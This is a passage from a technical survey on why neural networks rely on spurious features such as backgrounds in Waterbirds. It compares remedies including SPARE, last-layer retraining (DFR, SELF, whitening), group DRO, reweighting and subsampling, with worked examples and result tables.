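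- for the core feature, the number of examples in the class;
- for the spurious feature, the number of examples in the class that have it, minus the number in the other class that have it.

If the data contain 500 cows, 475 of them on grass, and 25 camels on grass, the count for the cow feature is 500 and the count for grass is 475 − 25 = 450. Their ratio is 0.9, as in the first step of the four-point dataset. Grass contributes more than the cow once its vector is more than about 5% longer than the cow's.

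In Waterbirds, landbirds outnumber waterbirds on land backgrounds by 3,498 − 56 = 3,442, and waterbirds outnumber landbirds on water backgrounds by 1,057 − 184 = 873. If the theory carries over, the network should learn to associate land with landbirds about four times as fast as water with waterbirds. This agrees with the higher error on waterbirds on land, though networks trained on Waterbirds usually start from pretrained weights, which the theory does not cover.

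A further theorem describes the point at which the network has roughly reached the best linear model. Yang and colleagues divide the noise in each feature by the length of its vector, calling the result R_s for the spurious feature and R_c for the core feature. If the classes are balanced and the labels are +1 and −1, the core feature contributes at most about √2·R_s/R_c to the output on majority examples. When R_s is a tenth of R_c, this bound is about 0.14, so the network relies almost entirely on the spurious feature, even if the core feature is a better predictor.

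The bound guarantees nothing when the core feature is free of noise, since R_c is then zero. The theorem also requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, whereas in Waterbirds it is 5%. Yang and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that reliance persists for the rest of training. In their account, the spurious feature has already brought the loss on the majority close to zero, so little pushes the network away from it, and the more complex functions the network learns later overfit the small minority.

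Their analysis led to a method called SPARE. It trains a network for one or two epochs, then clusters the examples of each class by their outputs, which already differ between majority and minority examples. It then trains on a sample in which small clusters appear more often. SPARE needs no group labels for the training set, though Yang and colleagues used group labels in the validation set to choose the epoch for clustering. Its worst-group accuracy was 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA, compared with 62.6% and 47.7% for ERM. SPARE's Waterbirds figure is about what Kirichenko and colleagues got from ERM when the background carried no information.

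SPARE also found a correlation that nobody had deliberately added to a set of photographs sorted into nine broad classes. Its clusters showed that a network associated green leaves with insects and therefore misclassified many frogs. Accuracy on the frogs that did not fit the correlation rose from 80.8% with ERM to 92.3% with SPARE.

### Where the explanations compete

In all these explanations, a network first learns features that are large, frequent or simple. The explanations differ on which of these properties matters. Puli and colleagues point out that simplicity, as Shah and colleagues define it, cannot explain their own results, because the core and spurious features they used are equally simple. The four-point dataset supports the same objection. But size and frequency cannot explain why networks relied on a noisy feature and ignored 49 perfect ones. Each property can evidently cause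 reliance without the others, so the explanations conflict only if one property is treated as the only cause. The background in Waterbirds probably has several of these advantages, since it usually fills more of the picture than the bird, and telling forest from water may be easier than telling puffins from pigeons.

The theory of gradient starvation needs a similar qualification. Puli and colleagues show that its proofs assume training examples are almost at right angles to one another, which is far from true of their data. The proofs therefore do not cover this failure, although this does not undermine the general mechanism.

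The results conflict more sharply about the end of training. Shah and colleagues note that their networks learned boundaries with very small margins, although boundaries that used all the features would have had larger ones. This seems to contradict any explanation based on max-margin classifiers. The conflict arises partly because Shah and colleagues measure the distance from an example to the boundary, while the theorem of Soudry and colleagues is about the size of the weights. These measures are equivalent in a linear model but not in a neural network. Still, the result is a reason not to apply the geometry of linear classifiers directly to networks.

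The explanations also differ on whether more training helps. Reliance caused by statistical skew should slowly fade, while reliance caused by geometric skew or easy memorisation should remain. The large gain in ERM accuracy on waterbirds on land between the first epoch and the 300th is compatible with both, because by then the network could still have been improving or could have been close to its limit.

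Like reweighting, resampling should stop helping once the network gets close to a max-margin classifier, so it offers another test. SPARE's high score on Waterbirds suggests that much of the reliance on the background arises early in training and that balanced sampling can prevent it, at least when training stops well before convergence.

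## Probing trained networks: which features they have learned

A network that labels a puffin in a forest "landbird" may never have learned what a puffin looks like, or it may have learned this but still give the forest more weight. Worst-group accuracy is equally low in both cases, and theories such as simplicity bias are compatible with either. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by changing the test images and by checking what information the network's internal features contain.

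### Birds on grey backgrounds

Kirichenko and colleagues tested each of the ERM networks from their correlation-strength experiment twice, once on pasted scenes and once on the same birds against plain grey. All the networks started from ImageNet pretraining, that is, from weights trained on a large collection of ordinary photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Training data | Pasted scenes | Grey background |
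|---|---|---|
| 50% correlation | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% correlation | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% correlation | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

On pasted scenes, accuracy falls steeply as the correlation gets stronger. On grey backgrounds, it varies by less than two percentage points, and even the network trained without counterexamples recognises 94% of birds in its worse class.

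The same final layer produces both sets of answers, so the bird must influence the output in both. The network probably adds up evidence from the bird and the background. Suppose a puffin contributes +2 towards "waterbird" and a forest contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network misclassifies the puffin. On a grey background, which contributes roughly nothing, the total is about +2 and the network classifies the puffin correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues checked this by passing birds alone and backgrounds alone through a network trained on Waterbirds. The two scores added up to approximately the score for the combined image. The network has apparently learned to recognise the bird but gives it too little weight relative to the background.

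A grey background also makes images easier to classify in general, because it contains nothing distracting. But the network trained without a correlation gains only about three points from it, compared with 20 and 56 points for the other two networks trained on pasted scenes.

Kirichenko and colleagues also reversed the task, training the network to recognise the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. With a 95% correlation, worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on the combined images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. The failure is nearly symmetrical, so it cannot arise only because backgrounds are easier to learn than birds.

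### Decoding the core feature

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested networks on Dominoes, a family of datasets in which each image consists of two smaller ones, one above the other. The top image, a handwritten 0 or 1, is the spurious feature. The bottom image determines the label and is harder to classify. Depending on the dataset, it shows a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The networks started from random weights, and the top image matched the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of training images. At 100%, the networks relied on the top digit alone and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%.

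Blacking out the top half of an image is not a clean test of what such a network has learned, because an empty half looks more like a 1 than a 0. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore used a method called decoding. They froze the network and trained a logistic regression on group-balanced data to predict the label from the outputs of the network's last convolutional layer. If the regression does well on images whose halves disagree, the frozen features must contain information about the bottom half.

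At 95% and 99% correlation, the decoded accuracy almost matched that of a network trained on the bottom halves alone. At 100%, it was still high for digits and clothes, but not for cars and trucks, where the core feature is much harder than the spurious one.

Decoding can succeed even if training taught the network nothing about the core feature. As a control, Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks only to tell 0 from 1, then used their features to classify the bottom halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for the digits, 92.1% for the clothes and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Networks trained at 100% correlation did clearly better than this baseline only on the digits, where their accuracy was 99%. Networks trained at 95% and 99% correlation did better on all three datasets. The evidence that ERM learns the core feature is therefore good when the training data contain some counterexamples, but much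 weaker when they contain none.

Some features can be decoded from a network before any training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) decoded an object's colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of an untrained network. They also found that training can make useful features harder to decode. In one experiment, each input was a string of 32 bits. Half of the bits encoded an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the other half encoded a hard one, which takes several layers. When the hard feature matched the label 90% of the time and the easy one 80%, the network still relied mainly on the easy one, and the hard feature was difficult to recover from the last hidden layer, even with a nonlinear decoder.

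About a fifth of that network's training examples contradicted the easy feature, so counterexamples do not guarantee that a network represents the more reliable feature. However, the network had only 256 training examples, and its task was very different from recognising birds. Kirichenko and colleagues accept that researchers can construct such cases, but argue that networks represent the core feature well in many practical ones.

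### Retraining the last layer

If a network represents the core feature but gives it too little weight, refitting the final layer should be enough to correct it. Kirichenko and colleagues call their method for this deep feature reweighting (DFR). It has five steps:

1. Train a network with plain ERM on the full, skewed training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Discard the final linear layer and pass held-out images through the rest of the network. A ResNet-50 turns each image into 2,048 numbers, which are then rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
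3. Keep all the held-out images from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others. The Waterbirds validation set gives 133 images per group, or 532 in total.
4. Fit a logistic regression to these images with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute weights and sets many of them to exactly zero. To choose the strength of the penalty, fit on one half of the validation set and compare worst-group accuracy on the other half.
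5. Repeat the draw and the fit ten times and average the weights. The result is the new final layer.

The penalty matters because there are nearly four times as many features as images. Without it, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%. The full results were as follows:

| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, retrained | Average, ERM | Average, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
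| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages are weighted by the training proportions, which reward use of the spurious feature, so a fall is to be expected.

Retraining also removes most of the variation between ERM runs. ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before retraining and from 88.0% to 93.1% after, across eight combinations of learning rate, weight decay, batch size and data augmentation. Much of the spread in published ERM scores may therefore come from the final layer.

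Reusing training examples in steps 2 to 5 works less well than using the validation set. Worst-group accuracy was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA and 58.0% on CivilComments. The network has already fitted the training counterexamples, partly by memorising them, so their features differ from those of new examples from the same groups. A final layer fitted to these features relies on details that new examples lack. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues left the minority groups out of the ERM stage and used them only for retraining. Accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA and 66.5% on CivilComments, even though the network had learned its features without any counterexamples. On Waterbirds it hardly changed (89.9%). The validation set may work better there simply because it contains 133 waterbirds on land, compared with 56 in the training set.

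Another comparison supports the theory that reweighting stops working once a model can fit all the data. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the final layer on all the training images, sampling each group equally often, worst-group accuracy was 76.5% on Waterbirds and 56.1% on CelebA. Subsampling the same images gave 90.2% and 80.7%. The comparison is not exact, because only the subsampled runs used the L1 penalty and averaged ten fits.

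### What pretraining contributes

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) measured the quality of each network's features by fitting a new final layer on group-balanced held-out data. Any remaining differences in accuracy between networks then came mainly from their features.

By this measure, ERM features are about as good as those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. On Waterbirds, retraining raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90%. Group DRO evidently improves the final layer rather than the features. Regularisation also had little effect on the features. Early stopping did not generally improve them, and networks trained without weight decay or data augmentation were still highly competitive after retraining.

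Architecture and pretraining mattered much more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and found that worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with ERM's average accuracy. Before retraining, the relationship was looser, and many networks with quite different averages had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, showed no general advantage over convolutional ones. ConvNext, a large convolutional network, did best, and retraining raised its worst-group accuracy from 88.9% to 97.2%. If the study used the standard labels, a score above about 93% means the network learned some of the mislabelled landbirds as exceptions.

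Results from pretrained networks weaken the case that ERM on Waterbirds teaches a network about birds. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and, without training its features on Waterbirds, fitted a final layer to the balanced validation images. It reached 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. A ConvNext pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, whose classes include many of the Waterbirds species, reached 94.0% this way and 94.3% after training on Waterbirds. Most of the bird features were therefore present before ERM began, which could also explain the high scores on grey backgrounds. Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

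Kirichenko and colleagues separated the two sources of features by also training networks from random weights. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

| Features | Final layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | ERM | 6.9% | 39.8% |
| Trained from scratch | Retrained | 53.9% | 85.0% |
| ImageNet only | Retrained | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| ImageNet, then trained on the dataset | Retrained | 92.9% | 88.3% |

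On Waterbirds, the network trained from scratch has poor bird features. Even after retraining, its average accuracy is 62.6%, compared with 50% for guessing between the two classes. The background may have kept it from learning about birds, but 4,795 images may also be too few for a network to learn to recognise birds from scratch. Training another network from scratch on balanced backgrounds would help distinguish these explanations.

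CelebA, with 162,770 training images, is better evidence that ERM itself learns core features. After retraining, the network trained from scratch came within about three points of the pretrained one and beat the unadapted ImageNet features by 12 points. It must have learned much about hair colour during ERM, even though gender was correlated with the label. A small network trained from scratch on coloured digits gave a similar result. When colour matched the class 95% of the time, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%, close to the 94.5% that ERM reached without any correlation. This is weaker evidence than CelebA, because the features of an untrained network might also separate digits fairly well.

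### How many group labels retraining needs

DFR needs group labels only for the held-out data. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, asked whether it needs even those. They retrained the final layer on held-out data with balanced classes, ignoring the groups, and compared this with their own version of DFR and with a method called SELF (selective last-layer finetuning):

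| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced retraining | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| SELF | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

Class-balanced retraining, which uses no group labels, matches DFR on Waterbirds, but only because the validation set has balanced backgrounds, so balancing the classes also balances the groups. On CelebA, whose validation set is about as skewed as its training set, class-balanced retraining scores 13 points lower than DFR.

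SELF recovers most of this loss. It compares the predictions of the fully trained network with those of an earlier checkpoint from the same run, selects the held-out examples where the two differ most, and adjusts the final layer on these examples. They include a larger share of worst-group examples than the held-out set as a whole. SELF needs class labels only for the selected examples, which make up less than 3% of the held-out set. It still uses some group labels to choose its settings, though LaBonte and colleagues found that 1% of the usual number was enough.

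They also reported a "free lunch" from splitting the training data in two, training with ERM on one part and retraining the final layer on the other with balanced classes. This beat class-balanced ERM on all the data by up to 17 points, although both parts had the same group imbalance.

Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, varied the ratio of minority to majority examples from 0.05 to 1 in both the training data and the held-out data used for retraining. Retraining clearly beat ERM only when the held-out data were better balanced than the training data. When both were equally skewed and no class balancing was used, retraining brought no clear gain on any of the four datasets. The earlier gains on CelebA and CivilComments came largely from a weak ERM baseline, which used a form of class balancing that lowers worst-group accuracy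 on those datasets. The gain on Waterbirds came from the balanced validation set.

Hill and colleagues first suspected that retraining works because gradient descent on new examples approaches a max-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature, but their measurements did not support this. After ten times the usual number of steps, the final layer had still not converged to the max-margin solution. On Waterbirds, the smallest margin in a group correlated only weakly (about 0.28) with the group's test accuracy. Max-margin theory may therefore describe a limit that final layers do not reach in normal training.

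Other methods that retrain only the final layer use the network's errors to find minority examples. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability that the ERM network assigns to the correct class and γ controls how strongly errors count. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the features of a class-balanced set of training images until a final layer trained on them has a low loss on the validation images that are hardest for the current classifier. The rest of the network stays frozen, and the method needs no group labels for training.

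### Why the final layer gives the bird too little weight

One reason may be that the background accounts for more of the variation in the features. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, studied linear classifiers fitted to frozen features. They divide the feature space into uncorrelated directions, where λₖ is the variance along direction k, and let vₖ be the classifier's weight on that direction after rescaling it to unit variance. The max-margin classifier then minimises

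v₁²/λ₁ + v₂²/λ₂ + …

subject to the usual margin of at least 1 on every example. If the variance is 100 along one direction and 1 along another, the same influence on the score costs a hundred times less along the first. A classifier will therefore tend to use the background if the background varies more than the bird in the network's features. An L2 penalty has the same effect. This resembles the simulations of Puli and colleagues, in which the spurious feature had an advantage because of its larger scale.

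Whitening removes this advantage by transforming the features so that every direction has the same variance, and it needs no group labels. On Waterbirds, Holstege and colleagues found that whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a class-balanced logistic regression by 13.5 points and also improved DFR. Rescaling each feature separately, as in step 2 of DFR, leaves the features correlated, so some directions still have more variance than others. On Waterbirds, this rescaling did about 10 points worse than leaving the features unchanged, even though it made the classifier rely less on high-variance directions, so variance cannot be the whole explanation.

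On MultiNLI, whitening did not significantly change worst-group accuracy, although it shifted the classifier towards lower-variance directions. Negation words may not correspond to a high-variance direction.

Changing the final layer cannot help if the features do not contain the core information in a form that a linear classifier can use. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that DFR can improve worst-group accuracy on medical data but leaves the classifier susceptible to spurious correlations. On chest X-rays, where a drain used in treatment is spuriously correlated with a collapsed lung, Izmailov and colleagues found that retraining often brought little improvement. They suggest a more favourable explanation, that ERM may already have weighted the features correctly.

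## Trials of remedies that use group labels in training

Last-layer retraining uses group labels only after ERM has trained the rest of the network. Group DRO, reweighting and subsampling use them from the start, so the minority groups can influence every layer. These three methods need a group label for every training example.

### The worst-group objective

ERM minimises the average loss over all training examples, so large groups dominate it. Group DRO averages the loss within each group and minimises the largest of these averages. If L_g(θ) is the average training loss on group g of a network with weights θ, the aim is to find

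min over θ of [ max over g of L_g(θ) ].

Suppose that, partway through training on Waterbirds, the average losses are 0.05 for landbirds on land, 0.9 for landbirds on water, 1.5 for waterbirds on land and 0.1 for waterbirds on water. The ERM loss is about 0.11, because landbirds on land make up 73% of the training set. The group DRO loss is 1.5. Halving the loss on waterbirds on land would lower the ERM loss by less than 0.01. It would lower the group DRO loss to 0.9, and landbirds on water would become the worst group.

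Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the loss on the worst distribution in a chosen set, commonly every distribution within a certain distance of the training data. Sagawa and colleagues point out that this common choice can produce overly pessimistic models, because the worst distribution in such a set may be implausible. In group DRO, the set contains only mixtures of the known groups. Earlier researchers had used it for changes in class proportions or data sources. Sagawa and colleagues studied it in networks large enough to fit all their training data.

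### Alternating between group weights and network weights

An earlier algorithm for group DRO picked the group with the highest average loss at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. The weights start equal and always add up to 1. Each step has three parts:

1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances for all groups, then pick a random training example from that group and compute its loss ℓ.
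2. Multiply the group's weight by e^(η·ℓ), where η is a step size, and divide all the weights by their sum. This is an "exponentiated gradient" step.
3. Take a gradient step on the network's weights to reduce the loss on this example, with the size of the step multiplied by q_g.

In practice, they used batches of examples instead of single ones. An epoch took less than 5% longer than with ordinary gradient descent.

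The table shows one update for the losses above, with η = 1 and all four groups updated at once. The last column gives each group's share of the training set, which is its weight under ERM.

| Group | Loss | Old weight | e^loss | New weight | Weight under ERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.05 | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Landbird, water | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.46 | 0.27 | 0.04 |
| Waterbird, land | 1.5 | 0.25 | 4.48 | 0.49 | 0.01 |
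| Waterbird, water | 0.1 | 0.25 | 1.11 | 0.12 | 0.22 |

If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise the weight of waterbirds on land to 0.71. Step sizes are usually smaller in practice. Idrissi and colleagues used η = 0.1, which would raise this weight only from 0.25 to 0.27 in the first update. The weights depend on all the losses so far, so a group that has had high losses for a long time keeps a high weight for a while after the network improves on it.

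Sagawa and colleagues proved that the algorithm converges if the loss is a convex function of the model's weights, as it is for logistic regression. A convex function is bowl-shaped, so every local minimum is also a global one. Let m be the number of groups and T the number of steps, and suppose that the loss is at most B_ℓ, its gradient at most B_∇ in length, and the weight vector at most B_Θ in length. If we average the model's weights over all the steps, the expected worst-group loss of the resulting model exceeds the lowest possible value by at most

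2m · √( 10 · (B_Θ²·B_∇² + B_ℓ²·ln m) / T ).

Halving this bound takes four times as many steps. The bound also grows with the number of groups. Going from 4 groups to 64 multiplies it by at least 16, so the same guarantee takes at least 256 times as many steps. When the algorithm reuses a fixed training set, the guarantee covers the training loss, not the loss on new images.

Neural networks have non-convex losses, so Sagawa and colleagues relied on experiments for these models. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026), which analyses a single artificial neuron, notes that most guarantees for distributionally robust optimisation still cover only convex problems.

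### Why group DRO needs regularisation

If a network fits every training example with almost no loss, its loss is close to zero in every group. It is then nearly optimal for both ERM and group DRO, however badly it does on new counterexamples. Sagawa and colleagues therefore ran group DRO with the same three training set-ups that they had used for ERM. The table gives accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and training | ERM, worst group, test | Group DRO, worst group, training | Group DRO, worst group, test | Group DRO, average, test |
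|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, 300 epochs | 60.0 | 100.0 | 76.9 | 97.4 |
| Waterbirds, strong L2 penalty | 21.3 | 97.5 | 84.6 | 96.6 |
| Waterbirds, 1 epoch | 6.7 | 74.2 | 86.0 | 93.2 |
| CelebA, 50 epochs | 41.1 | 100.0 | 41.1 | 94.7 |
| CelebA, strong L2 penalty | 37.8 | 93.4 | 86.7 | 93.5 |
| CelebA, 1 epoch | 25.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 91.8 |
| MultiNLI, 20 epochs | 65.7 | 99.0 | 66.4 | 82.0 |
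| MultiNLI, 3 epochs | 66.0 | 83.3 | 77.7 | 81.4 |

On CelebA, group DRO without strong regularisation was no better than ERM. With a strong penalty or early stopping, its worst-group accuracy more than doubled, while ERM's fell. A regularised network cannot fit every training example. Under ERM, its errors are mostly in the small groups, but group DRO spreads them much more evenly. Regularisation also narrows the gap between training and test accuracy, so group DRO's good training accuracy on the worst group carries over to new images.

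Sagawa and colleagues found that early stopping improved the BERT model's worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI, but L2 penalties from 0.01 to 10 did not.

The paper reports that group DRO performs similarly to ERM when both train to convergence. This holds for CelebA and MultiNLI but not for Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy was 76.9% for group DRO and 60.0% for ERM. The gap is more than six times the sampling error, and group DRO's average accuracy was no lower. Differences between training runs may explain part of the gap, since ERM scores on Waterbirds vary so much. The group weights may also have shaped the early epochs, with 300 epochs being too few to undo their effect. In theory, the influence of example weights fades only gradually, as the network's own weights grow.

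### Adjusting for group size

Even with a strong L2 penalty, group DRO's training accuracy exceeded its test accuracy by 15.4 points for waterbirds on land, but by only 1.0 point for landbirds on land. Equal training losses therefore lead to unequal test losses, and the smallest group has the highest test loss.

Sagawa and colleagues compensated by adding C/√n_g to the training loss of each group, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group and C is a constant to be tuned. The form of this term comes from standard bounds on overfitting, which typically shrink with the square root of the sample size. With C = 2, the adjustments for Waterbirds are:

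| Group | Training examples | 2/√n_g |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird, land | 3,498 | 0.034 |
| Landbird, water | 184 | 0.147 |
| Waterbird, land | 56 | 0.267 |
| Waterbird, water | 1,057 | 0.062 |

For two groups to have equal adjusted losses, the smaller group must have the lower training loss. For example, if landbirds on land have a loss of 0.30, waterbirds on land need a loss of about 0.07 for their adjusted losses to be equal. The added terms do not depend on the network, so their gradient is zero and they affect training only through the group weights. In ERM, they would add a constant to the average loss, which would not affect training.

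Under the strong L2 penalty, the adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gap between training and test accuracy varied less between groups, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Among values of C from 0 to 5, C = 2 gave the best worst-group validation accuracy on Waterbirds. At C = 4, the network did better on the small groups but worse on the large ones. Choosing C by worst-group validation accuracy requires group labels in the validation set as well as the training set.

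### Comparison with reweighting

Reweighting is simpler because the group weights stay fixed. Sagawa and colleagues implemented it by sampling each group equally often. They then tuned ERM, reweighting and group DRO over the same penalty strengths and stopping times, and for group DRO also over C:

| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Worst group | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
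| Waterbirds | Average | 97.0% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | Worst group | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| CelebA | Average | 94.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | Worst group | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |
| MultiNLI | Average | 82.8% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

On the two image datasets, reweighting achieves most of group DRO's improvement over ERM. On MultiNLI, reweighting does no better than ERM, while group DRO gains 11 points. The smallest MultiNLI group makes up 0.7% of the training set, so sampling the groups equally shows the network each of that group's examples about 23 times as often as ERM does. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that reweighting overemphasised this group at the expense of the others. Group DRO avoids this because a group's weight stops rising relative to the others once its loss is no longer higher than theirs.

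Could some other choice of fixed weights have matched group DRO? Sagawa and colleagues proved that such weights exist when the loss is convex and the set of possible models is convex and bounded. They also constructed a counterexample for non-convex losses, with two training examples and a model with one parameter. A simplified version has three settings of the parameter:

| Setting | Loss on example 1 | Loss on example 2 | Worst loss |
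|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Compromise | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Group DRO selects the compromise, which minimising a weighted average never does. With weights w and 1 − w, the compromise always has a weighted average loss of 0.6, while the better of A and B has at most 0.5. This could not happen with a convex loss, because the setting halfway between A and B would then have a loss of at most 0.5 on both examples.

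The counterexample shows that reweighting can fail for this reason, but it doesn't show that this happens in real networks. Even when the right weights exist, finding them is no easier than solving the group DRO problem. The usual weight, one divided by the group's size, is a rule of thumb.

### Subsampling

Subsampling can help even when a model fits all its training data because, unlike reweighting, it changes the max-margin classifier. It balances the groups in Waterbirds by keeping all 56 waterbirds on land and a random 56 images from each of the other groups, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images. In CelebA, it leaves 5,548 of 162,770 images, or 3.4%. Training then minimises the plain average loss on the remaining images.

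Sagawa and colleagues found that larger models had lower worst-group error on both datasets when trained on subsampled data, but higher worst-group error when trained with reweighting. On CelebA, a large subsampled model had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best reweighted model, a small one trained on all the images. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. Large ERM models had an average error of 4.6%, so the improvement on the worst group came with a much higher average error.

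### Equal tuning for every method

If researchers tune a new method more carefully than its baselines, its advantage may come from the tuning. Idrissi and colleagues therefore gave every method the same tuning budget as their ERM baseline. They included versions of reweighting and subsampling that balance only the classes and need no group labels for training. All the methods used group labels in the validation set. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

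| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Class reweighting | 86.1% | 82.9% | 68.0% | 67.5% | 76.2% |
| Class subsampling | 82.4% | 79.9% | 64.9% | 51.2% | 69.6% |
| Group reweighting | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Group subsampling | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

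Group labels help much less on Waterbirds here than in the comparison by Sagawa and colleagues. Group DRO beats ERM by less than two points instead of 28, mainly because the ERM baseline is much better. Group DRO also scores four points lower than before, perhaps because Idrissi and colleagues do not appear to have used the group-size adjustment. Its scores varied widely across the five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points.

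The three methods that use group labels in training differed statistically significantly only on MultiNLI. Group DRO's lead in the mean comes entirely from that dataset. On the other three datasets, group subsampling is ahead by about one point on average. Group reweighting did slightly better than ERM on MultiNLI in this study, so its failure in the earlier study may have been partly due to tuning.

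Idrissi and colleagues suggest that group DRO does better on MultiNLI because the spurious correlation there is mild. Only about 7% of the training pairs contain a negation word, so a network has to learn other features. Balancing the groups removes the correlation, but subsampling keeps only 4% of the data, and training with reweighting has to stop after a few epochs. The weights in group DRO can settle somewhere between no balancing and full balancing. This explanation is a conjecture, which they illustrate with a single hand-picked sentence.

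The settings that worked best on Waterbirds fit the theory well:

| Method | Learning rate | Weight decay | Best epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group reweighting | 0.00001 | 1 | 3 |
| Group DRO | 0.00001 | 1 | 6 |
| Group subsampling | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 175 |

Unlike subsampling, reweighting and group DRO needed very strong regularisation and early stopping. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points for group reweighting and 10.3 for group DRO, but by only 1.5 for group subsampling. An epoch of subsampling also took about a seventh as long as one of group DRO. They therefore recommend trying subsampling first.

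They also note that reweighting with early stopping resembles subsampling. If an epoch on Waterbirds consists of 4,795 draws, with each group equally likely to be drawn, three epochs include each waterbird on land about 64 times but miss about a third of the landbirds on land. The best reweighted network was therefore never trained on much of the largest group, landbirds on land.

### Balancing only the classes

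Class balancing requires the least extra labelling of these remedies because the class labels are already available. It can also hurt performance, as the low scores for class subsampling show. LaBonte and colleagues traced this to how the groups are divided between the classes.

Waterbirds has 3.3 times as many landbirds as waterbirds. Class subsampling discards landbirds at random until the numbers match, which reduces the landbirds on water from 184 to about 56. Their share of the training set falls from 3.8% to 2.5%, so the larger of the two minority groups becomes rarer. In CelebA, the larger class is people who are not blond. It contains similar numbers of men and women, so discarding examples from it leaves neither group rare, and the share of blond men rises from 0.9% to 2.9%. Accordingly, class subsampling lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and raised it on CelebA.

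Another way to balance the classes is to keep all the data and either sample each class equally often or give the smaller class more weight in the loss. On CelebA and CivilComments, both methods worked at first, but worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training runs to no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfit the minority group within the smaller class because its examples appear so often. Idrissi and colleagues had good results with class reweighting on the same datasets, but they used group labels to decide when to stop training.

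LaBonte and colleagues proposed combining the two approaches by discarding part of the larger class, for example until the ratio is 2 to 1, and then sampling both classes equally often. On Waterbirds, a ratio of 2 to 1 gave 81.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 79.9% for equal sampling of all the data. A ratio of 3 to 1 did best on CivilComments, with 77.6%, and plain class subsampling did best on CelebA, with 74.1%. On all three datasets, selecting the method by its accuracy on the worse class, which requires no group labels, led to the same choice as selecting it by worst-group accuracy.

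The experiments on model size showed that the balancing method also affects whether larger networks help. The largest gains in worst-group accuracy, up to 40 points, came among models that did not fit all the training data, and the clearest losses came on CivilComments. Average accuracy rose with size in every case, even where worst-group accuracy fell. Similarly, Hill and colleagues found that with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, the choice of balancing method greatly affected worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA but barely affected average accuracy.

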